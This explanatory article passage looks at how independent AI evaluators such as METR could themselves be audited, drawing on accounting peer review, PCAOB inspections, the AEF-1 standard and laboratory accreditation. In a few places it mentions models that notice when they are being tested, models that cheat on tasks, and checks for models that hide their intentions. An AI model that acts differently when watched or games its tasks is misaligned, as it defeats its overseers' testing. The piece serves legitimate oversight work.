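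Deep audits need many people. METR has placed six people inside Anthropic. Doing the same at five developers would take 30, more than half of METR's staff, and somebody would still have to build the tests. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that in another project, METR spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviews, mainly to find out whether the company's research was speeding up. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that's right, evaluators will have to work faster or hire more people to keep up.

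Auditors could save some effort by assessing companies instead of individual models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic reviews of this kind are more promising for misalignment than assessing each model at its release. If four companies each had three major releases a year, they would need 12 release reviews, but perhaps only two or three joint reports. Each joint report would take much more work, though, and all four companies would have to grant access at the same time.

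### What more staff wouldn't fix

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He thinks short testing periods, limited connections to the models and the cost of good tests are all "downstream of this problem". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Evaluators would not get more notice by hiring more staff.

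Axios also reported that tests become less useful over time, a problem that more staff would help with. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, described "a crisis in benchmarking". If every model scores 95 percent on a test, he said, the companies may be training on it. Cisco had to write a new test for its own security models because it had no better way to measure them. Someone has to keep replacing old tests, and every evaluator and developer wants to hire the people who can do it.

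Personal ties to the companies are also hard to avoid in such a small field. NPR reports that METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. A strict ban on such ties would make auditors more independent but could leave almost nobody to do the audits.

### Whether the science is too weak for an audit

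Some researchers doubt that even a well-staffed auditor could learn much from testing AI. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI properly, and that each step from a model to a full system to a group of agents adds more things that can change the result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the settings in which the model was tested. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to test models without the models noticing.

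Standards bodies are cautious for similar reasons. NIST, the American government's standards institute, doesn't expect the standard it proposes in *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* to prescribe particular methods, because methods are changing too fast. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of governments, published its first best practice guide, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, only in July 2026.

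If the critics are right, an auditor who declares a model safe is claiming something nobody knows. But an auditor can still report which dangers the company tested for, on which version of the model, and with how many attempts, staff and days. It can establish these facts without a theory of how models deceive people. The industry partly accepts this use of outsiders. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's evaluations or claims about critical capabilities and safeguards.

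An audit of the staff, time and procedures behind a company's safety tests is much better at exposing bad testing than at confirming good testing. Suppose a company says it tested a model "extensively" for biological risk. The auditor reports that two biologists spent six days on it, ran nine of the 14 tests in the safety framework, and used a version three weeks older than the one on sale. Readers can see that something is wrong without trusting any of the tests. If the auditor instead finds 12 biologists, 60 days and all 14 tests, readers learn that the company tried hard, but the tests themselves may still be poor.

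The critics don't dismiss every result either. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't pursuing some long-term goal beyond it.

### Accountants who reviewed one another

Financial auditors had agreed-upon accounting rules and decades of experience, but they still did a poor job of checking one another. From the late 1970s, the big American audit firms belonged to a peer review scheme. Every three years, a team from another firm read a sample of each firm's audit files and reported on whether its quality controls worked, and no big firm ever failed this review.

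Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, in 2001, and Andersen announced at the start of January 2002 that it had passed. A month earlier, its client Enron, an energy company that had kept huge debts off its books, had gone bankrupt. Andersen staff had shredded documents about the Enron audit. Clients left through the spring, and in August Andersen stopped auditing public companies.

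Deloitte may have reviewed Andersen honestly. Andersen audited more than 2,000 public companies, so a reviewer who picked 100 files at random would have had at most a 5 percent chance of picking Enron's. But the scheme also made bad audits harder to find. Audits that were already the subject of a lawsuit were the most likely to have gone wrong, and reviewers generally left those to another committee. Each big firm also knew that another big firm would soon review its own files, which gave it a reason to be lenient.

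AI evaluators would probably find it even harder to be strict with one another. There are far fewer of them, they write papers together, and they may need each other's support in the next dispute with a developer over access.

### The board that replaced peer review

In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a nonprofit controlled by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers. A firm can't audit a company listed in the United States unless it registers with the board and accepts inspections. Every year the board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects most others at least every three years.

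An inspection goes roughly like this:

1. Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, mostly those they think are risky, and within each audit they pick the hardest parts, such as how a bank valued its loans.
2. They read the auditors' working papers and interview the people who did the work. They don't repeat the audit. They ask whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion.
3. They look at how the firm runs itself, including how it assigns and pays its partners and how it monitors its own work.
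4. The board publishes the serious deficiencies it found in individual audits, without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then.

The board can also fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Inspectors look for risky audits, so these rates don't describe audits in general. A deficiency means the auditor had too little evidence, and the client's accounts may still be correct.

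Foreign audit firms provide some of the best evidence on whether inspections work. Many of them audit companies listed in the United States, but some governments, including China's, refused to let the board's inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared firms that the board could inspect with firms that it couldn't. The firms it could inspect more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The two groups had looked about the same before inspections started. Countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways, so the comparison is less reliable than the Gujarat experiment, but it suggests that the prospect of an inspection makes auditors more careful.

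DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, report that when inspectors found more faults in an audit firm's audits of internal controls, the firm then told more clients that their controls were inadequate. The firms gave more of these bad opinions to clients whose accounts were wrong at the time, so they seem to have become better at finding real problems, rather than just protecting themselves. They also charged more, presumably because they did more work.

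Stricter oversight also drove some audit firms out of the market. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that they were generally worse auditors than the firms that stayed. American companies could manage without them, but AI evaluation has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, so an inspector who closed the weakest third would leave some developers without an auditor.

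Between 2015 and 2017, senior people at KPMG, another of the largest firms, obtained the board's confidential lists of the KPMG audits it was about to inspect. The lists came from former board employees whom KPMG had hired and from a board employee who hoped for a job there. KPMG staff then went back over some of the files before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Anyone who inspects AI evaluators will have to hire from the same small group of people as the evaluators, and will face the same danger.

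Political support for the board has weakened too. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the final law left this out. The board's chair resigned that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman. For 2026 the SEC approved a budget of about $362 million for the board, roughly 9 percent less than the year before. The budget is still about five times METR's new commitments, and it pays only for checking auditors, not for the audits themselves.

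Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the board. They also propose an accreditation programme with several grades and separate endorsements for specialities, so that a firm could qualify to audit hacking tests but not biology tests. Neither exists yet. They recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers start by paying for published assessments of how good current audits and auditors are, which wouldn't require a new law.

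### AEF-1

For now, evaluators mostly follow rules they wrote themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, the first standard for groups that evaluate frontier AI, on 4 December 2025. The Forum is a network of evaluation groups that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results.

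AEF-1 says that the company under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including any shares a competitor holds in it and any project staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor. The standard also says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days of access, and it asks evaluators to answer questions about the conditions they worked under. SecureBio's disclosure about its four days with Astra came from this checklist, so the standard has already led to the publication of something that OpenAI had little reason to advertise.

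NPR reports that several organisations have adopted AEF-1 voluntarily. SecureBio and METR both use the checklist.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the field's ties to industry, thinks the standard has many gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist covers whether evaluators work for the company during the evaluation, but not whether they left last month or have a job offer. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous four years. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the correct checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have disclosed the talks even though the checklist didn't require it.

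He also notes that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still has the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under the standard but could carry on. (Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.)

The Forum could close both of these gaps with a few extra questions. Evaluators also fill in the checklist about themselves, which is a harder problem to fix. AEF-1 has no inspectors like the board's to check the answers against the files, so it is weaker than even the old peer reviews in accounting. But it is more than a formality, because SecureBio and METR have used it to publish facts that embarrass a developer or themselves.

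### How testing laboratories get accredited

Laboratories that test water, blood or building materials have a stricter system, with ISO/IEC 17025 as the international standard for their competence. A European technical report on AI already refers to that standard, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*.

A laboratory applies to an accreditation body for particular tests, such as measuring lead in drinking water. Assessors check the staff's training, the equipment and the records, and they watch analysts carry out the test. The laboratory has to show that its method can tell water that contains lead from water that doesn't, and estimate how far off its results might be. The assessors then return regularly. Accreditation covers only the tests on the list, so a laboratory accredited to test for lead can't claim that its arsenic test is accredited too.

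Laboratories also have to compare their results with other laboratories' where they can. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same sample to all of them and gives each a score:

z = (x − X) / s

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and s is the amount of variation the organiser considers normal. A score between −2 and 2 is usually fine, and one beyond 3 in either direction means something went wrong. If the water contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre, s is 1 and a laboratory reports 13.5, its score is 3.5 and it has to find out why.

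This would be hard to copy for AI because usually nobody knows the true value, X. Suppose five evaluators measure how often a model completes a hacking task, and they get 20, 21, 22, 25 and 60 percent. The fifth evaluator may have made a mistake, or may be the only one that got the model to show its full ability. In chemistry, the organiser can add a known amount of lead to the water. An AI organiser could train a known flaw into a model, much as Houston's quality staff make up cases, but this would show only whether evaluators find flaws of that kind.

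Accreditation bodies also need checking, and other accreditation bodies do it. Andersen passed review under a similar arrangement. But each European country has a single national accreditation body, and these bodies may not compete with one another, so they have less to gain from being lenient.

### Checks that could start now

Some of these checks need agreement on how to test a model, and others don't.

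| Check on an AI evaluator | Could it start now? |
|---|---|
| Full disclosure of money, shares, recent jobs and job offers | Yes, and an inspector could compare the answers with contracts and tax filings |
| Inspection of the evaluator's files | Yes, to see whether the evidence supports each published claim |
| Record of the time, staff and access the evaluator asked for and got | Yes, AEF-1 already covers part of this |
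| Several evaluators testing the same model | Yes, to learn where they disagree, but not to pass or fail them |
| Accreditation for a particular test | Only for tests with a stable method and a known right answer |
| A verdict on whether the evaluator's tests were good enough | No, this needs agreed methods first |

File inspections are probably the most useful place to start, because they rely least on scarce expertise. If an evaluator reports 500 attempts at a task, an inspector can count them in the log without knowing how to write the task. Accountants and laboratory assessors could learn to do much of this, so inspections wouldn't take many people away from testing models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September that sets up a register of AI evaluators in California, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*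 (2026), and inspectors could use it to find evaluators to inspect.

Having several groups test the same model costs more, but evaluators already want it. The open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks companies to embed more than one organisation and let them publish how their conclusions differ. If METR and Apollo disagreed about whether a model hides its intentions, readers would at least know how unsettled the question was.

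Accreditation will take longer, and its usual form may never suit AI very well. The method for finding lead in water can stay the same for decades, but a hacking test can become too easy for new models within a year, perhaps before the evaluator has shown that it works and an assessor has approved it. ISO/IEC 17025 laboratories can sometimes get a "flexible scope", which lets them change their methods without a new assessment each time if they validate every change. If AI evaluators had a similar scope, assessors would have to concentrate on how they build new tests and show that they work, because the test an assessor watched might be out of use by the next visit.
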